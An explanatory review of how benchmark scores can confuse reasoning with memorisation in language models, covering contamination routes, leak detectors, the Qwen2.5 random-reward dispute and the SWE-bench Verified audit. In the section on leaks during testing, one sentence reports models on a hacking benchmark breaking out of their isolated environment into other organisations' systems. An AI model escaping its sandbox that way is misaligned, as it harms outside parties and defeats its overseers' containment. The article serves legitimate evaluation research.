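# Distinguishing reasoning from memorisation in large language models: what benchmark results can and cannot show

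## What a reasoning score measures, and why several explanations fit it

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can produce text. To find out how well these models reason, researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model's score is usually the share of questions it answers correctly. A score of 90% is equally consistent with a model that worked out nearly every answer, one that had met many of the questions during training, or one that applied a familiar method to questions of a familiar type.

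The difference between reasoning and memorisation matters to anyone who wants to use a model on a problem that no test contains, and opinions on it differ widely. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts an Apple paper that called models' reasoning an illusion with models' gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### How developers train a language model

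Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its units act on one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into stages. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, many from the internet. A language model is trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the text before it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. This procedure favours both storing a page of school mathematics word for word and learning a method that fits many such pages, because either can lower the network's error on that page.

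Developers then post-train the model. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the procedure rewards the desirable ones and penalises the others. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding, the reward can depend only on whether the answer is right. This kind of training has produced reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps towards a solution, before they answer.

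### What the benchmarks ask

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and treated each as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon, such as mathematical reasoning. Such phenomena can't be observed directly, so a benchmark's value depends on its construct validity, the degree to which its score supports claims about the phenomenon. The usual metric, an exact match with a stored answer, is crude, and 81.3% of the benchmarks relied on it at least partly.

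GSM8K is among the most widely used reasoning benchmarks. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had human writers compose about 8,500 school-level problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one problem, reprinted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold in all. Half of 48 is 24, and 48 plus 24 is 72, but the score depends only on whether the model's final answer is 72.

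*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder benchmark of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 40% and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist got 90%. Reasoning models have since raised MATH scores steeply, and in July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six Olympiad problems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

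MATH takes some of its problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and these are at its top difficulty level. Each exam has fifteen questions with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. Candidates may not use calculators, so the questions use numbers that suit hand arithmetic. Bean and colleagues warn that success on these questions would not predict success on questions with larger numbers.

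*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) tests common sense rather than mathematics. Paid crowd workers wrote its 12,247 questions, each with five options, starting from a database of everyday concepts and the relations between them. One question asks where on a river a person can stand to watch water fall without getting wet. The options include "waterfall", "valley" and "stream", and the answer is "bridge". People got 89% right, against 56% for BERT-large, the best model tested.

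### Four routes to a right answer

A model can get Natalia's total right in several ways. One is item memorisation, in which the question or a close copy of it was in the training data and the model may output 72 because 72 followed those words there. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes an extreme case from 2021, in which the language model BART's accuracy on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training. The fall would probably be smaller in arithmetic, because a model could calculate an answer that was missing from its training data, which is not possible with a missing fact.

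A model may also have learned, from hundreds of similar problems, to halve the first number and add the result to the original. Applying such a routine without checking that it fits is pattern memorisation. The routine gives 72 here, but it would also give 72 if the question asked how many more clips Natalia sold in April than in May, where the answer is 24. Practice on similar problems does raise scores. In *TinyGSM* (2023), a model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) went from 44.6% to 68.2% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on synthetic problems in the same style. Fixed routines or better arithmetic could explain the gain.

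A model can answer some questions by associating words, without following any procedure. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives a CommonsenseQA item in which Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options are a race track, populated areas, the desert, an apartment and a roadblock. The link between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick the right answer.

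Finally, the model may compute the answer from the question, in steps that would change if the question changed. Writing out the steps can help. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model to give GSM8K answers without steps, accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. But in the same year, Hendrycks and colleagues found that models' own steps lowered their accuracy on MATH. Written steps also don't establish how a model reached its answer, because flawed steps sometimes end in the right number and the metric counts them as correct. Nwadike and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge the steps as well as the answer.

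### Rival definitions of reasoning

Researchers agree more easily on what reasoning excludes than on what it is. Among benchmark papers that defined the phenomenon they measured, Bean and colleagues classed 47.8% of the definitions as contested. Where no consensus exists, they suggest stating what does not count, which for reasoning would be repeating a memorised answer.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) defines logical reasoning as the process by which an agent uses logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. The novelty requirement excludes both recalling a solution and imitating steps seen before, but it is unclear how new the goal must be. Changing Natalia's 48 clips to 50 produces a new string of text but hardly a new problem. Judging novelty also requires knowing what the training data contained, which developers of leading models seldom disclose.

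Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search procedure. From an input x, the system computes a first state s₁ = f₁(x), then s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on, and it halts at the first state sₖ that passes a test H(x, sₖ). Both the choice of the next step and the number of steps k must depend on the input and on what the search has found so far, so a fixed sequence of operations does not qualify, however long it is. A model that uses such a search to solve a problem it has already seen is therefore reasoning under this definition but not under the first.

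A third approach is to change a task's rules and test whether the model still performs well. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) treats a task as a function f that maps an input x to an output y under a set of conditions w, called a world. Addition follows the same procedure in base 10 and base 9, but 5 + 6 is written as 11 in base 10 and 12 in base 9. A model with a general ability to add should do about equally well in both, while a procedure tied to base 10 should fail in base 9. The changed conditions only have to differ from the default, even if they appear in the training data, so outside researchers can apply this approach more easily than a test of novelty.

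The three accounts have enough in common for a working definition. From here on, reasoning means reaching an answer by steps that depend on the question's content and still work when that content changes.

Whichever definition one prefers, the boundary between reasoning and memorisation is gradual. Nwadike and colleagues compare a hypothetical model that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K with one that has seen 10,000. The first may still have to search for a solution to its next problem, while the second may need to do little more than repeat a familiar procedure, and no particular number of problems in between marks the change.

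People also recall methods when they reason. Hendrycks and colleagues, citing the mathematician George Pólya, note that people often solve competition problems by choosing among known techniques and heuristics. The researchers hoped that models would learn such heuristics from the training problems in MATH. A student who solves a quadratic equation by completing the square has remembered a method, but she reasons when she sees that it suits the equation and applies it to the particular coefficients. Recalling a routine is evidence that a model isn't reasoning only if the model applies the routine whether or not it suits the problem.

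### One score, many explanations

Suppose that a model answers a share m of a benchmark's questions from memory, always correctly, and gets the rest right at a rate r. Its accuracy A is then

A = m + (1 − m)r.

The benchmark reveals A and neither of the other two. For any score there is a whole range of pairs that fit, with r = (A − m)/(1 − m), and they make very different predictions for unseen questions of equal difficulty:

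| Share from memory (m) | Rate on the rest (r) | Benchmark score | Expected score on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 90% | 75% |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0 | 90% | 0% |

The accuracy gap, which is the difference between the last two columns, is accuracy on the original questions minus accuracy on the comparison questions, in percentage points. It equals m(1 − r), which is 15 points in the second row. Because m is multiplied by 1 − r, a capable model can memorise many of the questions and still have a small gap. With m = 0.60 and r = 0.98, for example, the gap is 1.2 points. A small gap is therefore good evidence that memory has not inflated the score by much, but the model may still have memorised many of the questions.

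Chance can hide a gap of that size. A score of 90% on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions has a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points either way, while a score of 75% on a comparison set of 100 questions has a margin of about 8.5 points. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

The formula also makes assumptions that may fail. It assumes that a model remembers an answer completely and correctly or not at all. To predict the score on unseen questions, it also assumes that the memorised questions are as hard as the others and that memorising one question doesn't help with another. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) could examine some of these assumptions directly. It compared pairs of models that were trained identically, except that one model's training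 data included certain test questions between 1 and 256 times. The other model's score showed what the first would have scored without contamination, which is the presence of test questions, answers or close paraphrases in the training data.

Memorisation depended heavily on repetition. Given one contaminated and one clean question, the team's detectors ranked the contaminated one higher only 52 to 56% of the time if the model had been trained on it once, and at least 98% of the time if it had been trained on it 64 or 256 times. Removing the memorised questions recovered the clean score when questions had leaked at random, but not when the hard ones had leaked.

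Removing leaked questions from a test can give a misleading score if those questions are harder or easier than the rest. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, which a model solves 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which it solves half the time, so its true accuracy is 70%. If 30 hard questions leak and the model memorises them, its score rises to 85%. Removing those 30 leaves mostly easy questions, so the score only falls to about 79%, which is still too high. If 30 easy questions leak instead, the score rises only to 73%, and removing them lowers it to about 61%, which is too low.

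A more serious limit is that r includes routines and word associations along with any reasoning, because they too carry over to new questions of the same type. A model with m = 0 could score the same on old and new questions and still get its whole score from pattern memorisation.

### Control sets and the difficulty confound

More tests of the same kind will not fix this. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes that scores on several mathematics benchmarks should converge if they measure one ability. That requirement is sensible, but leaked questions or shared routines could also make the scores converge. A control set helps because it adds questions on which reasoning and memorisation predict different scores. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) gives an example. When a small edit changes a question's meaning,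 a model that recalls the answer should repeat it, while a model that reasons should adapt. A model that reasons should also still answer correctly when the question is paraphrased, which may cause recall to fail.

The same logic extends to all four routes:

| Route to the answer | Paraphrase | New question, same type | Edit that changes the answer | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item memorisation | may fail | fails | old answer returns | old answer returns |
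| Pattern memorisation | works | works | fails if the routine no longer fits | fails |
| Word association | works if the cue words remain | works if similar cues are present | fails if the cues still favour the old answer | usually fails |
| Reasoning | works | works | works | works |

Now and then a benchmark contains such a contrast by accident. One of the sample problems that Cobbe and colleagues print has Tina buying three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink three sodas each, two drink four and one drinks five. That makes 22 out of 36, so 14 are left. The printed solution adds a stray 3 and arrives at 11. A model that computes the answer gets no credit for 14, and a model that outputs 11 has probably met the answer key. (The team put the share of problems with serious errors below 2%.)

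Memorisation can lower a model's score on a control set, as well as fail to raise it. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on genuine riddles paired with problems that resemble them but call for a plain answer. It reports that greater memorisation of a riddle multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on that riddle and by 0.76 on the problem resembling it. These opposite effects are hard to explain by a difference in difficulty alone.

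Most accuracy gaps are open to that objection, known as the difficulty confound: if the control set is harder, accuracy will fall with or without memorisation. The classic demonstration comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They split such a drop into three parts: adaptation to the old test, a systematic difference between the two sets, and chance. The sets were too large for chance to explain the drop. Adaptation should have hurt the newest models most, since their designers had had the longest time to tune them to the old test, but those models lost the least and the ranking barely changed. When the team kept only the easiest candidate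 images, accuracy returned almost exactly to the original scores. The new images had been slightly harder, which a single model's drop could not have shown.

With language models, the confound can also work in the opposite direction. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that easy questions tend to be short and formulaic and to recur online, so the questions a model has memorised may be the ones it would have got right anyway. The proposed remedy is to estimate each question's difficulty from reference models that predate the benchmark and compare only questions of matched difficulty. Comparing averages can mislead even when both question sets are clean. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) shows that two models may look tied on a test full of easy questions but differ clearly on harder ones.

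Another remedy is to use each question as its own control. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on the original wording with its accuracy on a paraphrase that requires the same skill. This avoids comparing older models with newer ones, which are both more capable and more likely to have been trained on the test questions. The result is narrow, however, because the same method solves the paraphrase, which therefore cannot expose a memorised routine. Changing the rules of a task can expose one, but Wu and colleagues attribute the resulting gap to overfitting only if the task is similarly hard under both sets of rules. Control sets that differ more from the original questions can separate more explanations, but it is harder to show that they are equally difficult.

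## How test questions enter training data, and how leaks are detected

A control set reveals memorisation indirectly, through a difference between two scores, whereas contamination detectors search for the leaked questions directly, either in the training data or in traces they left in the model. Detectors mainly provide evidence of item memorisation, because a routine learned from many similar problems involves no copied question to find.

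### Routes from a test to a model

The simplest route into training data is through the web. Benchmark authors publish their questions and answers, other people repost them, and developers collect those pages when they gather web text for training. Such leaks are common enough that a research workshop keeps a public database of them. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) lists 566 reports that 23 contributors had submitted by June 2024. Test questions can also enter through fine-tuning after a model's release, such as when researchers type them into a chatbot whose developer trains on users' conversations.

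A test can also leak through reworded or translated questions. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model reached GPT-4's level after training on rephrased test questions. The rewording may be unintentional, because developers often train models on questions written by other models. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) warns that such synthetic questions can closely mirror a benchmark.

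An accident of this kind came to light in July 2026, involving Soofi S, a German-English model with 30 billion parameters. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) explains that the consortium meant to include practice questions in the pretraining data, reworded only from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, has no training portion, but the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face lists all its questions under the default label "train". The consortium's software selected data by that label, so it added reworded test questions to the training data in both languages.

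Nobody noticed the leak during training. The model's GPQA score climbed from 32.3 to 43.4 points, a gain within the normal range for other tests. Outsiders found the leaked questions only because the consortium had published its training data. The consortium then withdrew its GPQA results, which had put Soofi S 9.6 points ahead of a model with the same architecture on part of the test. Measuring how much of that lead came from the leak would require an otherwise identical model trained without those questions, like the ones Wei and colleagues made.

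Keeping a test private prevents leaks of its questions in any form, but Angulo and colleagues argue that it prevents nothing else. If a private medical test draws on published case reports, a model's training data may include the reports. A forecasting question becomes a factual question once the training data extend past the event. A model may also answer new questions by pattern memorisation if they follow a template it was trained on.

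Models that can search the web or run programs may find the answers during the test. Sometimes the answer is in the test environment, for example in a software project's version history, and sometimes the model finds the benchmark online. In July 2026, models taking a hacking benchmark broke out of their isolated environment and into other organisations' systems, although accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key. Checking the training data cannot detect leaks that happen during the test. Because a benchmark may leak in one run but not another, Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to review the transcripts and report the risk with each score.

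### Searching the training data

Researchers who have the training data can search them for the test. The usual method splits a question x into n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words, and computes

overlap(x) = (n-grams of x that occur in the training data) / (all n-grams of x).

A question counts as contaminated if its overlap with the training data exceeds a chosen threshold. The search looks for matching sequences of n words, so it flags common phrases if n is too small and misses edited copies if n is too large. For example, a 20-word question contains 13 eight-word sequences. Changing the tenth word breaks eight of them, and changing the seventh and fourteenth words breaks all 13, although a reader would still recognise the question.

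### Probabilities and the order of questions

Without the training data, researchers have to examine the model itself. Some models let them see the probability assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training raises the probability of the training text, so an unusually probable test question may have been part of it. Plain, predictable sentences are probable anyway, however. Min-K% Prob, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, therefore considers only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. If E is the set of those tokens, the score is their average log-probability:

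Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens xᵢ in E.

In the GSM8K problem about Natalia's clips, the name and the number 48 are hard to predict from the words before them. If a model gives these two tokens probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, the score, which is the average of their natural logarithms, is −3.9. Probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 would give −0.9 and suggest that the problem was in the training data. To set a threshold for suspicion, researchers need scores for text that was certainly not in the training data. If that text differs from the benchmark in style or date, the detector may respond to that difference instead of the leak.

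These probabilities carry some information about inflated scores, since models that assign GSM8K's text a higher probability tend to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, a newer set written to match it. They are much less useful for detecting reworded questions. Lan and colleagues tried a test that compares each question's probability with those of altered versions, and flags a benchmark if at least 85% of its questions stand out. For Qwen2.5-Math, whose developers had used MATH's training questions, 73% of the MATH questions stood out. The share fell to 19% when the team gave the model reworded questions.

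Oren and colleagues (2023) devised a test that needs no comparison text. The order in which a benchmark's authors list their questions is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should have no reason to assign that order a higher probability than any other. Statisticians call such questions exchangeable. The researcher joins all the questions into one long text in the published order, has the model compute its log-probability, and repeats this for m random orders. The p-value is

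p = (1 + number of random orders at least as probable as the published one) / (m + 1).

If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than all of 99 random ones, p is 0.01. That is strong evidence of a leak, because mathematical ability wouldn't make a model favour one arbitrary order over another. But the test fails if the questions were sorted by topic or difficulty, and it can't detect a leak in which the questions reached the model one at a time or in a different order. It also applies only to the benchmark as a whole, so it can't show whether a particular question leaked.

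### Completing the test from memory

In a simpler check, researchers give the model the first part of a question and compare its continuation with the real ending. They can also hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. They then count exact matches or measure how much the model's text overlaps with the original. Some endings are easy to guess, so a match is weak evidence of a leak without a baseline for comparison.

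*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) avoids the problem by checking whether models write out test questions when the input contains no part of them. For each of 20 benchmarks, the study gave four base models (models before post-training) a few solved examples and one question from the test set, then let them keep writing after they had answered. It counted a test item as leaked only if a model wrote out the complete question, including any options or context, and the reference answer.

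Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 85.4% of OpenBookQA's science questions and 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%, 0% and 0.8% respectively. In one case, ERNIE answered a HumanEval problem and then wrote out the next four in their published order, including the original's misspelling of "example". This is hard to explain unless the model was trained on the file.

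Even this strict rule produces some false alarms. For all four models, between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, a common-sense test whose sentences come in nearly identical pairs, appeared to have leaked into the training data. A model given one sentence of a pair may be able to produce the other even if it was not in that data.

### Adding examples and removing the steps

Worked examples in the input usually help a model with a new kind of question. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) turns this into a detector called CoDeC. It measures the model's confidence on each item of a dataset, first alone and then after other items from the same dataset. Items from an unseen dataset show the model something new about format and content, so its confidence should rise. If the dataset was in the training data, the examples add nothing and may interfere. The score is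 the share of the N items on which confidence falls:

CoDeC = (1/N) × (number of items with lower confidence after the added examples).

In the study's experiments, a dataset from the training data scored higher than an unseen one 99.9% of the time. CoDeC also responds to training on related material, such as synthetic imitations of a benchmark. This helps expose reworded leaks, but it means a high score doesn't establish that the test questions themselves were in the training data.

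Lan and colleagues' Zero-CoT Probe, from May 2026, makes the model give its final answer without a chain of thought. With open models, the researchers write the opening words of the final answer and have the model complete it. They instruct closed models to output only the final answer. A model that has linked a familiar question directly to its answer should still succeed fairly often, while a model that needs the intermediate steps should mostly fail.

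Some models can do short calculations without writing them down, so the team repeats the test on a reference set of problems with the same logic but new wording and new numbers of similar size. One original problem describes a 12-inch stack of six books with 80 pages to the inch, which works out to 160 pages per book. The reference version describes a 15-inch stack of five notebooks with 90 pages to the inch, or 270 pages per notebook.

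On problems from MATH's training portion, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct answered 53.1% correctly without writing out steps. It scored 47.1% on reworded versions with the same numbers, and 35.3% on the reference set, which used new numbers. Rewording therefore removed only part of the model's advantage on the original problems, and changing the numbers removed the rest. On GSM1k, which appeared too late for the model to have trained on it, the model scored 23.5% on the original questions and 22.0% on the reference questions.

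The team converts the p-value of such a gap into a "Contamination Confidence" C:

BF = 1 / (−e · p · ln p) if p ≤ 1/e, and 1 otherwise; C = BF / (BF + 1).

BF is an upper bound on how strongly the data favour contamination over its absence, and the second formula assumes that the two were equally likely beforehand. A p-value of 0.05 gives a BF of 2.5 and a C of 0.71, and a p-value of 0.001 gives a C of 0.98. C is therefore also an upper bound, and anyone with good reason to think a leak unlikely should use a lower figure. The probe also depends on the model skipping the steps, which Lan and colleagues expect to become harder to enforce on closed models through instructions alone.

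### Random rewards and the Qwen2.5 models

Leaks can mislead researchers about training methods as well as about models. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning raised the mathematics scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, released in 2024, even when the rewards were random. The same training brought little improvement in Meta's Llama 3.1. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5's training data included MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH on which much of this work relied.

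They gave the models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the continuation matched the missing text exactly:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (US school competitions) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. One MATH-500 problem asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B completed the question and gave the correct answer, seven, after seeing only the first 40% of the text, which doesn't mention 2²⁴.

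The two comparisons make this convincing. Llama's results show that the endings are hard to guess, and the 2025 test results show that Qwen2.5 can't generally guess endings either. The contrast is weaker when the models are given 80% of the text, because Llama then completed 17.8% of MATH-500 and both models completed a few AIME 2025 problems.

To find out whether the leak explained the effect of random rewards, Wu, Zhang and colleagues needed problems that Qwen2.5 could not have memorised. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of one to 20 steps from the whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The answers in this set, RandomCalculation, are often long decimals, which a model hardly ever gets exactly right. The team therefore gave partial credit. For an answer a and a correct value b, the reward was

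r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With these rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and overtook the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems that faded on ten-step ones, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

Part of the gain from random rewards on MATH-500 came from format. Before this training, the model did much worse when its input followed the standard chat layout, and training largely brought it back to the level it had reached without that layout.

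To explain the rest, the team points to the training algorithm's limit on how far each update can move a token's probability, here 20% either way. When rewards are random, the upward and downward pushes cancel out on average inside these limits. Above the upper limit the remaining push is downwards, and below the lower limit it is upwards. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so it stays roughly where it is. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the upward push remains, so the model becomes even more likely to write what it was already likely to write, which on a leaked test is often the memorised answer.

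There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's training data included MATH-500 questions, but weaker evidence that this leak caused the gains, because RandomCalculation also differs from MATH-500 in question type, answers and reward. The algorithm would reinforce any token the model already rated as highly likely, whether that rating came from a memorised answer or a reliable routine. Shao and colleagues had proposed that random rewards bring out useful habits the model already has, such as solving problems with code.

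Wu, Zhang and colleagues counter that the model's outputs before and after random-reward training overlapped far more on MATH-500 (0.601 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on five-step RandomCalculation problems (0.247). But training with correct rewards produced a similar gap (0.555 and 0.225), so most of the difference seems to come from the tests themselves. Repeating the training on unleaked competition problems, with the same right-or-wrong reward, would better distinguish the two explanations.

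### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Leaks also affect tests of practical work. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its repair satisfies tests that it can't see. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

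Serious flaws appeared in 59.4% of the audited tasks. Some tests rejected correct repairs because they required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. The audited tasks were among the hardest and don't represent the whole benchmark, but they include about 82 flawed tasks out of the benchmark's 500.

The flaws helped detect leaks, since a model that passes an unfair test probably has information that the task description left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the detail that a parameter with this name was added in about version 4.1.

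OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in SWE-bench Verified, for up to 15 turns per task, to find details they could only have memorised. GPT-5 had the solutions, so another model checked that its questions had not given too much away. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original repair or exact wording for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini produced details of the description and the complete repair. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so the audit doesn't show how much memorisation added to any model's score. The company has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

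Whether such knowledge counts as contamination depends on what the score is meant to measure. GPT-5.2 may have learned about `edit_only` from Django's release notes, as a human Django programmer might. That knowledge is legitimate if the test measures skill with Django, but it undermines a claim that the model can repair unfamiliar code from a description.

Newer models show similar signs of leakage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent rules from the hidden tests on nine of them, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. In a separate run, the researchers had Kimi K3.1 Pro list its instructions for a Bach-style harmonisation task. It named the four vocal ranges that the hidden test uses, although the task doesn't specify any. Any harmony textbook gives the conventional ranges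 for choral voices, so this example is weaker evidence of a leak than a recalled parameter or a copied typing error.

### From exposure to memory, and from silence to absence

A model may work out the answer to a question even if the question was in its training data. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) searched the training data of Meta's first Llama model for questions from 13 benchmarks and flagged more than half of the questions, on average, in eight of them. Yet on some benchmarks, including the common-sense tests COPA and SiQA, the study found no significant gain in score from contamination. Lan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-Math, which did much better on familiar problems than on their reference versions when it had to answer immediately. The difference disappeared when it could write out its steps.

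The results for ERNIE allow a rough estimate of how much leaked questions inflate a score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports an "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every leaked question as wrong and lowers ERNIE's GSM8K result from 91.2% to 17.2%. That would be a fair estimate of ERNIE's ability only if it could solve none of the leaked questions without having seen them. The 17.2% comes entirely from the 19.9% of questions with no detected leak, so ERNIE got about 86% of those right, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. If the questions with no detected leak really are unleaked, and are as hard as the rest, the inflation is about five points instead of 74. Neither assumption is safe, and ERNIE may have answered some of those questions using routines it learned from the leaked ones.

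Clean results are just as ambiguous, because a model can have a low rate under the strict rule even if it was thoroughly exposed to the problems. ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval but only 6.1% of HumanEval+, an extended version of the same problems. The second rate is probably lower because the strict rule requires the exact reference code, which differs between the two versions.

Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors on models they had deliberately contaminated. Detection weakened markedly, and in one setting nearly all the detectors did about as well as random guessing, even though the leaked questions had raised the models' scores. One reason is that developers don't release the chains of thought they train on, so a detector can use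 only the question and answer. Another is that contaminated models also became more confident on similar questions they had not seen, which shrinks the difference between seen and unseen questions that most detectors rely on. The Zero-CoT Probe did detect contamination in two models that Lan and colleagues had fine-tuned on reworded questions and then trained with reinforcement learning, but both models were fairly small.

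The strength of a clean result as evidence against a leak depends on how often the detector misses leaks. Suppose a detector flags 10% of contaminated benchmarks and 5% of clean ones. If the probability of a leak was 50% before the test, a clean result lowers it to about 49%.

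## Commonsense and multiple-choice questions that can be answered by association

A model can answer a question correctly without making the inference the question's author intended, even if the question never leaked into the training data. In the CommonsenseQA item from Nwadike and colleagues, for instance, Sammy wants to go "where the people were", and the word "people" is enough to suggest the correct answer, "populated areas". A contamination detector would not flag such an answer.

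Researchers look for such shortcuts with partial-input controls. They withhold a part of the question that the inference depends on and compare the model's accuracy with chance, which is 1/k for a question with k options. An early example comes from natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone. It got about 67% right on one popular test, twice the chance rate, partly because crowd workers had often used words such as "nobody" when writing contradictions.

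The shortcuts a control can reveal depend on what it withholds from the model. Sammy's five options alone give no clue to the right one, so the item would pass an options-only test. The clue is the association between the question and the right option. To expose it, a researcher could delete everything in the question except the word "people", or change the question so that Sammy wants to avoid people, which would make the desert, another of the options, a better answer.

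### HellaSwag without its questions

In HellaSwag, a commonsense test published in 2019, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a scene. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* reprints an item in which a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. In the correct ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. In one of the three false endings, she rinses the bucket with soap and blow-dries the dog's head, which would be odd after any opening.

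The first GPT model generated the false endings in HellaSwag, and an algorithm selected those that language models of the time classified as plausible. People scored about 95%, while the best models initially scored less than 50%. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 95.3%.

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, removed the opening of the scene from all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set and gave ten models only the endings. They later ran the same check on PIQA, which asks for the better of two ways to do an everyday physical task, and on WinoGrande, a test of pronouns:

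| Test | Model | Chance | Full question | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Qwen2.5 32B | 25% | 92% | 70% |
| HellaSwag | OLMo 2 32B | 25% | 86% | 50% |
| HellaSwag | Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 79% | 65% |
| PIQA | Gemma 3 12B | 50% | 86% | 77% |
| WinoGrande | Gemma 3 12B | 50% | 59% | 50% |

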